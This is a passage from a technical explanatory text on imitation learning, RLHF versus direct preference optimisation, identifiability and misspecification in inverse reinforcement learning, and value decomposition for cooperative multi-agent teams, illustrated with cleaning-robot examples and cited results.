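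Methods that match outcomes avoid the quadratic term. Suppose at every step, the learner's probabilities of being in each state and taking each action are within a total of e of the expert's. It then loses at most e per step and eT overall, or 1 in the example. The feature-matching guarantee of Abbeel and Ng has this form. But e now measures a mismatch in where the learner goes, which is harder to keep small than an error on the expert's states. The learner has to know how the environment works or practise in it, which also lets it learn to get back on course.

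The learner can also learn to recover from mistakes without a reward if the expert remains available. In the DAgger algorithm, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those labels. The loss is then about μeT, where μ is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards.

### When copying avoids the penalty

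Foster and colleagues argue that even plain copying can avoid the quadratic loss. The older analysis counted how often the learner's action differed from the expert's. They instead analysed the logarithmic loss, which practitioners already use, including to train language models:

minimise the sum of log(1/π(a | s)) over every recorded state s and action a

Their proof considers whole runs. If R is the largest possible total reward, the learner loses at most R times the probability that it disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run. This probability is the same whether we follow the expert's run or the learner's, so the analysis does not have to add a penalty for drifting into unfamiliar states. With n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

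loss ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and R = 100, the loss is at most 1.4 with 95% confidence. If the task is twice as long, R is 200 and the bound doubles to 2.8 rather than quadrupling.

This doesn't contradict the earlier arithmetic. A learner that errs in 1% of steps and can't recover still loses 37 steps out of 100. Foster and colleagues show that, with enough demonstrations, a learner is unlikely to make any mistake during a run, and that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the length of the run.

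The result requires that the candidates include the expert's policy, that the expert always act the same way in the same state, and that the policy use the same parameters at every step. If the learner needs a separate rule for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to T and the quadratic loss returns, though asking the expert for corrections can then help. When the policy shares parameters across steps, Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can improve on a loss proportional to T/n for every set of policies, even if it can question the expert.

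An expert who sometimes chooses at random, like the driver who takes the motorway on eight trips out of ten, is harder to copy. The loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss can grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that this is also unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner has access to the expert.

Foster and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the task and scaling the rewards to keep the total comparable. As the task became longer, the loss stayed the same for the robot and fell slightly for the game. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are probably easier for another network to represent than a person's behaviour. They expect that copying is often unstable in practice, and suggest that the assumptions in current theory are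 too coarse to explain why. The compounding-error argument is therefore a good reason to distrust cloning when the policy class is a poor fit for the expert, but it doesn't show that cloning must fail on long tasks.

### When judging is simpler than doing

A similar puzzle arises with language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works better than direct preference optimisation, even though both use the same human comparisons. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on these comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a reward model on them, then uses it to train the language model on fresh responses. Those responses contain no new human judgements, and information theory implies that passing the data through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any.

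*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) first proves that the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards and the optimisation is perfect. Both routes then maximise the likelihood of the comparisons.

They then compared the routes on a summarisation task, using the same data, starting model and training algorithm. In the longer route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results and preferred the summaries from the longer route. The reward model could even improve a policy already trained on all the same comparisons.

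Several explanations fitted these results poorly. Adding more texts nearly tripled the number of training examples but barely changed the result, so extra examples don't seem to explain the gap by making optimisation easier. The advantage remained when all the comparisons came from a single model, which suggests it didn't arise because reward models gain more than policies from varied data. Both routes also used the same penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so a difference in penalties can't explain the gap.

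Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A neural network can learn a simple function from fewer examples, even if it is large enough to represent a complicated one. The reward model therefore learns a simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while direct preference optimisation searches among all policies. Its implicit reward behaves more like an action value, which includes the consequences of later choices, so learning it is as hard as learning the policy.

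This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as doing. Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction in two ways:

| Task | Why judging is no simpler than doing | Gain from the longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word summaries | There is almost nothing to plan | About 1 percentage point in win rate at most |
| Summaries scored by ROUGE-L | Judging requires the reference summary, and copying it gives a perfect score | None |

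A second round of direct preference optimisation slightly raised the policy's ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary written by a person. This suggests the policy could still improve. On ordinary summaries, by contrast, the gain stayed between 10 and 12 percentage points as the researchers changed the number of comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size as the policy. This supports the idea that judging summaries is simpler than writing them, but it doesn't directly measure the complexity of either task. The two special tasks also differ from ordinary summarisation in other ways, such as two-word summaries leaving less room for one policy to be better than another. The explanation implies that the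 gap should vanish with unlimited data, but the experiments showed no sign of this. Swamy and colleagues reply that the available data is probably still far too small. Given the two tests, their explanation is the best supported of those they considered, at least for summarisation. They expect a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, but did not test this.

### How much data each route needs

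If the advantage of a reward is its simplicity, learning one should take fewer demonstrations than copying behaviour. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) studied how many demonstrations the approach behind maximum causal entropy and adversarial imitation needs. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features.

Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning bounded the error at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the bound required four times as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n, so twice as many are enough. This rate applies to the squared error in the reward weights and to the KL divergence between the expert's runs and the learner's. If each action has a certain outcome and some weights explain the expert exactly, standard large-sample theory predicts an average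 divergence of about d/(2n), where d is the number of features. With 20 features and 1,000 demonstrations, this is 0.01. The new theorem gives a bound of the same order for finite samples, once n is large enough.

The theorem requires different weights to produce different behaviour, since otherwise the data could not identify one set, but it doesn't require the demonstrations to cover every state. If no weights explain the expert exactly, the bound applies to the divergence beyond that of the best available weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that when outcomes are certain and the model is correct, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors. When outcomes are uncertain, nobody yet knows whether an algorithm can achieve the best possible accuracy with a practical amount of computation.

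Foster and colleagues prove the same d/n rate for cloning when the policy itself has a simple form with d features, so these rates don't make inverse reinforcement learning better in general. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that cloning is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning when the candidate rewards are the scaled logarithms of the policy's action probabilities. The two approaches therefore differ in which candidates they consider. Leaving computation aside, learning a reward is better when a few features describe the goal but the resulting behaviour is complicated, as in the maze. Cloning is better when the behaviour follows a simple rule that no reward in the chosen set would produce.

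If the designer's features include those of the true reward, matching them is enough to perform well, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. In some settings, this gives inverse reinforcement learning an advantage over cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are purely theoretical and do not show how well the rates predict performance on practical problems.

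## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

A designer who learns a reward from demonstrations usually wants to use it somewhere new, so the reward has to be right for situations the demonstrator never faced. Even with a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses, the designer will find many rewards that predict exactly the same behaviour, and some of them lead to bad decisions once the environment changes. If the model is wrong, the designer may misread the behaviour altogether.

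### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

We assume for now that the person is Boltzmann-rational. We also assume that the observer knows β, the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities, and has watched for long enough to know how often the person takes each action in each state. A reward is identifiable if it is the only reward consistent with these data.

Behaviour cannot distinguish a reward from a version of it changed by potential shaping. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels from the Boltzmann formula and the person behaves exactly as before.

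Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards that fit a given policy π under the maximum causal entropy model. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then makes π optimal and gives the states those values:

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Any two of these rewards differ only by potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. In a room with two states and two actions in each, the reward consists of four numbers, but the behaviour gives only two independent percentages, so two numbers remain free. The person's choice depends on the immediate reward plus the value of wherever the action leads, and the observer can't separate the two.

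The two-state room from the first section shows when this matters. Someone who wants a clean floor, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, sucks up the dirt 71% of the time when the room is dirty and waits 71% of the time when it is clean. The second reward below, which is the shaped version from that section with the value function as the potential, predicts the same percentages.

| Room now | Action | Reward for a clean floor | Second reward |
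|---|---|---|---|
| dirty | suck | 0 | 0 |
| dirty | wait | 0 | −0.9 |
| clean | wait | 1 | 0 |
| clean | dump | 1 | −0.9 |

These two rewards lead to different behaviour in another room, where a filter in the ceiling removes the dirt if the robot waits, but sucking only stirs up the dust and leaves the room dirty. Under the first reward, waiting is worth 9 and sucking 8.1, so the robot waits. Under the second, sucking earns 0 at every step and waiting loses 0.9, so the robot sucks forever and the room stays dirty.

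This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' theorem that shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment. Their bonus depends on where an action leads, whereas the table gives each action a fixed number based on where it led in the old room. If the second reward used their bonus, it would be 0 for any move that ends in a clean room and −0.9 for any that ends in a dirty one, and it would work in both rooms. Nobody watching the old room could tell the two versions apart, because sucking always cleaned it.

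*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this second kind of ambiguity S′-redistribution. It covers any change that moves reward between the possible next states of an action but keeps the average the same, and it allows any reward for transitions that cannot happen. The paper proves that Boltzmann-rational behaviour and maximum causal entropy behaviour each identify a reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. All the rewards that remain possible have the same optimal policies in the original environment, so the ambiguity does no harm if the robot works there with the same discount factor.

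### Watching the person in a second environment

An observer could settle the question by also watching people in the room with the filter. Someone who wants a clean floor waits there 71% of the time when it is dirty, while someone with the second reward sucks 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the same reward drives behaviour in two settings, with discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition functions T and T̃. Consider the equation

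w(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every state and action

The left side of the equation is the general form of a reward change that doesn't affect behaviour in the first setting, and the right side is the general form for the second setting. A change that affects behaviour in neither setting must have both forms. If the equation holds only when w or w̃ is the same in every state, the two sets of observations identify the reward up to an added constant, which never affects a choice.

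The rooms with and without the filter meet this condition. So do two people in the first room who share a reward but have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. A second room adds no information if every action has the same effect there as in the first. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations also need to be well conditioned. If the two settings barely differ, small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the estimated reward. In practice, different environments are probably easier to find than two people who share a reward but have different, known discount factors.

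### Assumptions about the reward's form

One environment can be enough if the observer knows something about the reward. Suppose it depends only on the state. In the room without the filter, both states offer the same two destinations, so the difference between their values equals the difference between their rewards. The person's preference for sucking over waiting is then

log(0.71/0.29) = 0.9 = γ × (R(clean) − R(dirty))

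and the clean room must be worth 1 more per step. The second reward drops out because it depends on the action. When outcomes are certain, Cao and colleagues show that this approach identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or from one of the two, and links can form chains. If the person also cares about effort, a state-only reward may fit badly or not at all.

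Economists often assume instead that they know the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents this as the classical identification result of Magnac and Thesmar (2002). It works because the formula for R(s, a) has one free number per state, and knowing one reward per state fixes them all. But if the assumed anchor rewards are wrong, the other rewards can be wrong too. If an observer assumes that waiting is always worth 0, the cleaner's behaviour implies a reward of 9 for sucking up dirt and −9 for dumping it. That reward would favour leaving a window open if the wind blew in fresh dirt for the robot to collect.

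In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use a preference for simple rewards. They study rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity arises again at every step. One of their methods finds the reward with the fewest changes that still explains the behaviour. It works backwards from the last step, extending the current interval as long as a single constant reward can explain it, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the exact minimum in polynomial time. They also search for rewards that combine as few features as possible, by solving an easier approximate problem.

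They tested the first method on a grid of 25 cells where the reward changed five times over 50 steps. It found all five changes from the exact policy or from 8 million recorded runs. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million runs and 1.1 with 200,000, which are still very large amounts of data for such a small problem. The second method did well in a transfer test, where the researchers learned the reward on an open grid and then used it to plan on a grid with barriers. The resulting policy gave sample runs of the correct behaviour an average log-likelihood of −1.252, nearly as good as the −1.250 from the true reward. Two earlier methods scored −1.32 and −1.35, although one of them had the true features. This test shows that the assumption can resolve the ambiguity, but because it used the exact policy, it doesn't show how well the method works with little data.

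### Choosing the tasks

Observers can learn much more if they design the tasks themselves. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a part the person brings to every task and a known part specific to each task. The person acts optimally for the sum of the two. For a self-driving car, the known part might reward parallel parking, while the person's part includes not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

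Their method for finding the person's part is a binary search. In every state except one reference state, the person can stay forever or move to the reference state, which is worth 0. They stay if their own reward for the state plus the task's reward is above 0. Suppose their own reward for some state is 0.3, and the observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1:

1. The task adds 0. The person stays, so their reward is at least 0.
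2. The task adds −0.5. The person leaves, so it is at most 0.5.
3. The task adds −0.25. The person stays, so it is at least 0.25.

Ten demonstrations narrow the range to 0.002. Each demonstration covers every state, so a thousand states need no more demonstrations than ten states do. The known task reward also fixes the scale, which a perfectly rational person's choices between unknown rewards can't do.

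Nobody can usually arrange a person's life into such tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that arrive in an arbitrary order. The agent proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still possible, acts on the one at its centre, and cuts the ellipsoid through the centre after each mistake. If the reward has d unknown parameters, the total number of mistakes is at most

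2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 1,570 mistakes, no matter how many tasks follow. In the worst case, any algorithm must make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

This guarantee covers the agent's performance but does not ensure that it will identify the reward. If the same task keeps repeating, the agent can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more. It also learns nothing from tasks where every action has the same effect. But the agent only needs to know the parts of the reward that affect its tasks, which seems a more sensible target than full identification. The drawback is that a person has to be there to notice mistakes, and the first mistake in an unfamiliar task could be serious.

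### Comparing sources of evidence

Comparisons, demonstrations and other data leave different amounts of ambiguity about the reward. Skalse and colleagues rank these sources by which rewards they can't distinguish, even with unlimited data. Source A is no more ambiguous than source B if any two rewards that A can't distinguish are also indistinguishable using B. By the same test, a source is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards it can't distinguish give the same result for that purpose.

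The table runs from the least ambiguous source to the most ambiguous.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every run | Shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state; any reward for moves that never occur |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; any reward for moves that never occur |
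| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy behaviour | All potential shaping; all S′-redistribution |
| Optimal behaviour, with ties broken evenly | Every change that leaves the same actions optimal |

Comparisons reveal almost as much as exact scores because the errors in them carry information. If someone prefers one clip to another 73% of the time, its return must be higher by 1 when β = 1, whereas an error-free comparison would show only which clip is better. For the same reason, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one. But errors are informative only if they depend on the reward. A person who acts at random in a fixed share of cases and optimally in the rest reveals no more than someone who always acts optimally.

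Combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone when each contains information the other lacks. But each source in the table contains all the information in the ones below it, so with unlimited data from one environment, demonstrations add nothing to comparisons. The benefit that Jeon and colleagues found from using both therefore comes from needing less data.

Each of the four sources is enough to find an optimal policy in the original environment, but none determines the reward for an impossible move. This was the problem in the room with the filter. A designer could reduce it by asking people to compare imagined clips, including one where the robot vacuums and the room stays dirty.

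### People who make mistakes of an unknown kind

So far the observer has known how the person turns a reward into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward and a planner. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both the reward and the planner from it.

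Suppose someone always cleans the room when it is dirty and always leaves it alone when it is clean. Each of these pairs explains everything they do:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead to get the highest return | 1 for each step with a clean floor |
| Plans ahead to get the lowest return | −1 for each step with a clean floor |
| Follows the same routine whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
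| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for others |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for others |

Any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. The second pair describes an anti-rational person, who hates clean floors but acts in ways that produce them. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because someone who minimises the negated reward behaves the same in every environment as someone who maximises the original. The remedies of Cao and colleagues and of Amin and colleagues work only if the observer has already chosen a planner.

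A robot in this position has no safe policy. If the floor starts dirty, the return for a clean floor ranges from 0 to 9, depending on the policy. Keeping the floor clean loses nothing if the person likes clean floors and 9 if they hate them. A policy that earns 4.5 loses 4.5 either way. The two possible losses always add up to 9, so every policy risks losing at least 4.5.

Preferring the simplest explanation would probably not pick out the pair that people would call reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a short addition turns a program for any pair that fits the behaviour into a program for the policy. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra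 instructions, so they are close to this minimum. The anti-rational pair is hardly longer than the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs. The reasonable pair must also specify which of the person's actions were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is likely to be more complex than the degenerate pairs.

This part of the argument is admittedly only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language where the reasonable pair has the shortest description. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. The argument about minus signs seems the hardest to defeat by changing the language, because a language would have to be quite strange to need a lot of code for negation.

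People still routinely read each other's intentions, and they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that no observation could establish. One weak assumption, that people usually do better at getting what they want than at getting the opposite, is enough to rule out the anti-rational planner. But we can't tell from that assumption whether a smoker who says they want to quit wants to smoke.

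### How wrong can the model be?

Any practical model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it is useful to know which errors matter. A wrong β does little harm. If the person in the first room has β = 5, an observer who assumes β = 1 infers that sucking is better by 4.5 when the true difference is 0.9. The inferred reward is five times too large, but it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The scale matters only if the robot has to weigh this reward against another, such as the cost of electricity or someone else's wishes.

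The shape of the noise may not matter much either. The Boltzmann formula ranks actions by how often the person takes them. If the most frequent action in each state is the best one, the inferred reward will make that action optimal in the same environment. But errors that consistently favour the same wrong action do matter. Someone who means to tidy up but is too tired on nine evenings out of ten will appear to prefer the dirty room by log 9, or about 2.2.

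*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) developed a general theory of wrong models of a person's behaviour and characterised exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024) then found, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, that a very mild error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

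When a person is nearly indifferent, a tiny change in their behaviour can reverse the optimal policy of the inferred reward. If they choose sucking 50.1% of the time, the inferred reward favours sucking, and at 49.9% it favours waiting. The observer can't be sure that the stakes are low just because the choices are nearly even, since a careless person with strong preferences behaves in the same way as a careful person with weak ones.

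Reward inference can also fail when it assumes the wrong discount factor or dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a model of behaviour is not robust to a wrong discount factor if potential shaping of the reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, and not robust to wrong dynamics if S′-redistribution leaves it unchanged. The three standard models, which assume optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy behaviour, are robust to neither error.

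To see why for the discount factor, compare someone who wants a clean floor with someone whose reward for each move is as follows:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| dirty to clean | −4.5 |
| dirty to dirty | 0 |
| clean to clean | 1.5 |
| clean to dirty | 6 |

This is again the clean-floor reward after shaping, so the two people behave identically if both have a discount factor of 0.9. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.5 therefore draws the same conclusion about both. But at 0.5, the first person would do best to keep the floor clean and the second would do best to dump the dirt and leave it there, so the observer must be wrong about at least one of them.

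Mistaken beliefs about the dynamics are at least as common. A person who doesn't know about the ceiling filter will keep vacuuming in the room where vacuuming doesn't help. An observer who assumes the person knows about the filter will conclude that they enjoy vacuuming or like dust.

These theorems are about the worst case among all possible rewards, so they don't show that inference usually fails. Restricting the candidate rewards can reduce the error. If the observer in the first room assumes that the reward depends only on the state, then with a discount factor of 0.5 they infer that the clean room is worth 1.8 more than the dirty one. The true difference is 1, but the observer still correctly concludes that the person wants a clean floor.

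### Modelling the mistakes

One response is to include people's mistakes in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe 2015 work by Evans and others that used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t days away counts for, say, 1/(1 + t) of its full value.

Suppose going to the gym takes 3 units of effort on the day and brings 5 units of benefit the day after. The evening before, the effort counts for 1.5 and the benefit for 1.67, so the person signs up. In the morning, the effort counts for 3 and the benefit for 2.5, so they stay in bed. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because one day's delay multiplies the effort and the benefit by the same number. An observer who sees both decisions has evidence of the bias, which a model that treats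 errors as random would miss. But the observer still has to decide whether the evening's plan or the morning's choice reflects what the person wants, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

A designer also can't model every known bias by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann mention hundreds, along with forgetfulness and false beliefs. A second approach is to learn the planner from data. Researchers give people tasks with known goals, such as reaching a marked exit, and train a neural network to predict their actions, including mistakes. The researchers then use this learned planner to infer the reward in tasks where the goal is unknown.

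Known goals make it possible to distinguish the rational explanation from the anti-rational one, because people who planned anti-rationally would avoid the exit when they wanted to reach it. The method also assumes that people adopt the goals they are given and that they make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own. The second assumption is doubtful in the cases that matter most. For example, someone who never procrastinates during a one-hour experiment may put off a tax return for months.

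### Settling for bounds on future behaviour

An observer who wants to predict what someone will do next may not need the reward. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask which decisions by an AI system an observer can rule out in a new environment. They model the system as an agent that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will give the highest expected utility. The observer can see that utility and is uncertain only about the agent's beliefs. Their main assumption, which they call grounding, is that the agent knows the effects of its decisions in its training environment.

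In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0. In the training data, 40% of patients had a particular blood pressure. All of those patients did well under treatment 1, and half did well under treatment 2. The system must now treat patients who all have this blood pressure because of another drug. Which treatment will it choose?

The patients who already had that blood pressure contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the expected advantage of treatment 1. For the other 60%, the observer can't tell from the data what the agent believes would happen if their blood pressure changed. At the extremes, the agent may expect all of them to do well under one treatment and badly under the other, which adds or subtracts 0.6. So the agent's expected advantage for treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either choice. If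 90% of the patients had had that blood pressure and the contribution were still 0.2, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and the observer could be sure the agent would choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues also worked out bounds for weaker assumptions:

| What the observer assumes | Possible advantage of treatment 1 in the agent's view |
|---|---|
| The agent knows the effects of its decisions exactly | −0.40 to 0.80 |
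| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that is at least 90% likely to count a good outcome as good | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| It knows that blood pressure will change, but not how | −1 to 1 |

The last row is a general theorem. If the agent knows only that something will change, no amount of past behaviour lets an observer rule out any decision. Data from several environments give narrower bounds, much as a second room helped to identify the cleaner's reward. An agent that maximises utility only approximately is harder to predict, because the observer can rule out a decision only if another is better by a clear margin.

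Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer can see the utility, which avoids the main difficulty of reward inference. Bounds for a person whose reward is unknown would be wider, and they again stretch from −1 to 1 without an assumption about how the observed utility relates to the one the agent pursues. Even when the utility is visible, behaviour does not reveal some beliefs, such as the agent's belief about how much better or worse a patient would have done as a member of another social group. The possible values of this belief always span a range of exactly 1 that includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent means to be unfair, or that it is close to being fair.

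## Giving every agent the same team reward

The simplest way to reward a team is to give every agent the group's full reward. No agent can then gain at the group's expense, because anything that raises its reward raises everyone else's by the same amount. In the flat with two dirty rooms, a shared reward gave one robot a reason to leave room A to the other.

A shared reward also saves the designer from deciding how much to reward each agent's contribution. Suppose one robot moves the sofa so that the other can vacuum under it. If they share a reward, the designer only has to measure the dirt. Individual rewards would require a separate reward for moving the sofa, and if it were too high, the robot would keep moving the sofa even when this didn't help with the cleaning. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, let agents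 learn from the team reward alone, partly because individual rewards are hard to design well.

A team with a shared reward can still settle on a worse outcome than it could reach. For example, two robots might share a reward of 10 if they lift a sofa together, −5 if only one tries, and 0 if both leave it. If both are leaving it, neither gains by switching, because lifting alone would lower the reward from 0 to −5.

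### What the shared number hides

Suppose each robot can clean in two ways, one of which removes 1 more unit of dirt on average, and the amount each robot removes also varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2. A robot that sees its own result needs 32 trials of each method to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5. A robot that sees only the total for a team of fifty needs 1,600, even if its teammates never change what they do. (The next section covers a theorem about this cost.)

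Teammates' behavior changes because they are learning too. A robot may bump into a wall just as an unseen teammate finishes a room, and the team reward makes bumping into walls look useful. Sunehag and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier, in which two independent learners failed at a game with only three actions each and no states. Neither learner could distinguish its teammate's exploration from chance.

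One agent may also stop contributing. Sunehag and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem and illustrate it with two football players who share a reward for goals. Suppose the better player scores with 50% of its shots and the weaker one with 10%, though the weaker one could reach 60% with practice. For now, each shot the weaker player takes instead of its teammate lowers the team's expected score by 0.4 goals, so it learns not to shoot and never gets the practice. Sunehag and colleagues saw the lazy agent problem when a single learner controlled both agents.

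The lazy agent resembles a person who free-rides on colleagues to save effort, but it saves nothing by being lazy and would receive more reward if it learned to play well. Its laziness is therefore a failure of learning rather than of incentives, and a better learning method might fix it without any change to the reward.

### Splitting the team's value into parts

Sunehag and colleagues proposed such a method, value decomposition networks (VDN). Each agent i has a neural network that gives a value Qᵢ to each of its actions aᵢ, based only on its own history hᵢ of observations and actions. The team's value is the sum:

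Q_team = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared error

(r + γ max Q_team(next step) − Q_team(this step))²

where r is the team reward. No agent has a reward of its own. If the networks predict 2 and 1 and the team then receives 4 in a one-step task, the error of 1 pushes both predictions up. Over many trials, each network comes to account for the part of the return that its own history and action help to predict. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes this as learning to assign credit.

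The sum also makes it easy to choose actions. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions, but the sum is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest Qᵢ. So although the agents need to train together, they can act separately. On two-player maze tasks where each agent saw only a small area, VDN did much better than independent learners or a single learner that controlled both agents.

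A plain sum is more restrictive than it needs to be. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, noted that separate choices agree with the best joint choice whenever Q_team never falls as one agent's value rises:

∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX enforces this condition by combining the agents' values in a second neural network whose weights cannot be negative. Other networks set those weights from the full state of the environment, which is available in training but may not be visible to the agents when they act. An agent's value can therefore count for more in some states than in others.

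Rashid and colleagues compared the two methods on a two-step game in which one agent first picks which of two games the team will play. The first game gives the team a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. The second gives 8 if both choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. No sum of separate values for each agent fits the second game's rewards, and VDN estimated the 8 at only about 6.5, so the agent trained with it picked the first game. QMIX could represent the rewards, and its agent picked the second. In battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit, QMIX also outperformed VDN and independent Q-learning, with a considerable gain on a task that mixed different types of unit.

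The condition still rules out many team problems. As *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, it keeps the ranking of an agent's actions the same whatever its teammates do at that moment. The two cleaning robots break this rule, because room B is the better choice for one robot only if the other goes to A. If they try all four combinations equally often, the closest fits are:

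| Rooms visited | Dirt removed | Closest sum (VDN) | Closest fit under the QMIX condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in A | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| One in each | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Both in B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

VDN sends both robots to A, which is the mistake the shared reward was supposed to prevent. QMIX gives this outcome the same value as splitting up. If the robots settle early on one way of splitting up, both methods can learn to rank it highest, because they then fit their value estimates mostly to the combinations the robots try most often. But neither method can represent the whole problem unless the robots choose in turn or one can see where the other is going.

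### Independent learners catch up

By 2020, most new methods for cooperative teams estimated a joint value. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained agents without one, using PPO, the standard algorithm that did poorly in the Minecraft assistance game. Each agent estimated the team's return from its own observations and made an action more likely when the return that followed was higher than its estimate. With little tuning, this matched or beat the leading joint methods on a popular set of StarCraft tasks.

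Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that PPO may cope better with some of the changes that occur as teammates learn. This seems plausible because PPO limits how much each update can change a policy, so teammates change more gradually. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) extended the comparison to four sets of tasks, including a football simulator and the card game Hanabi. PPO methods often matched or beat competing methods in both final return and the amount of experience needed.

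These results weakened the case for special methods, but they come from simulated games that agents can easily play many times. A team of language models, by contrast, may work for hours on one task and receive a single score at the end.

### Training teams of language models

Many systems of several language models rely on instructions alone. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, argue that models need to train together to collaborate well. In their system, several models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and try again over several turns. A trained verifier estimates the probability that each answer is correct. With A agents and T turns, the reward for agent a's answer at turn t is

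[score of this answer + Σ γ^(t′−t) × average score of all A agents at turn t′] / Σ γ^(t′−t)

The sum in the numerator runs over the later turns, and the one in the denominator also includes the current turn.

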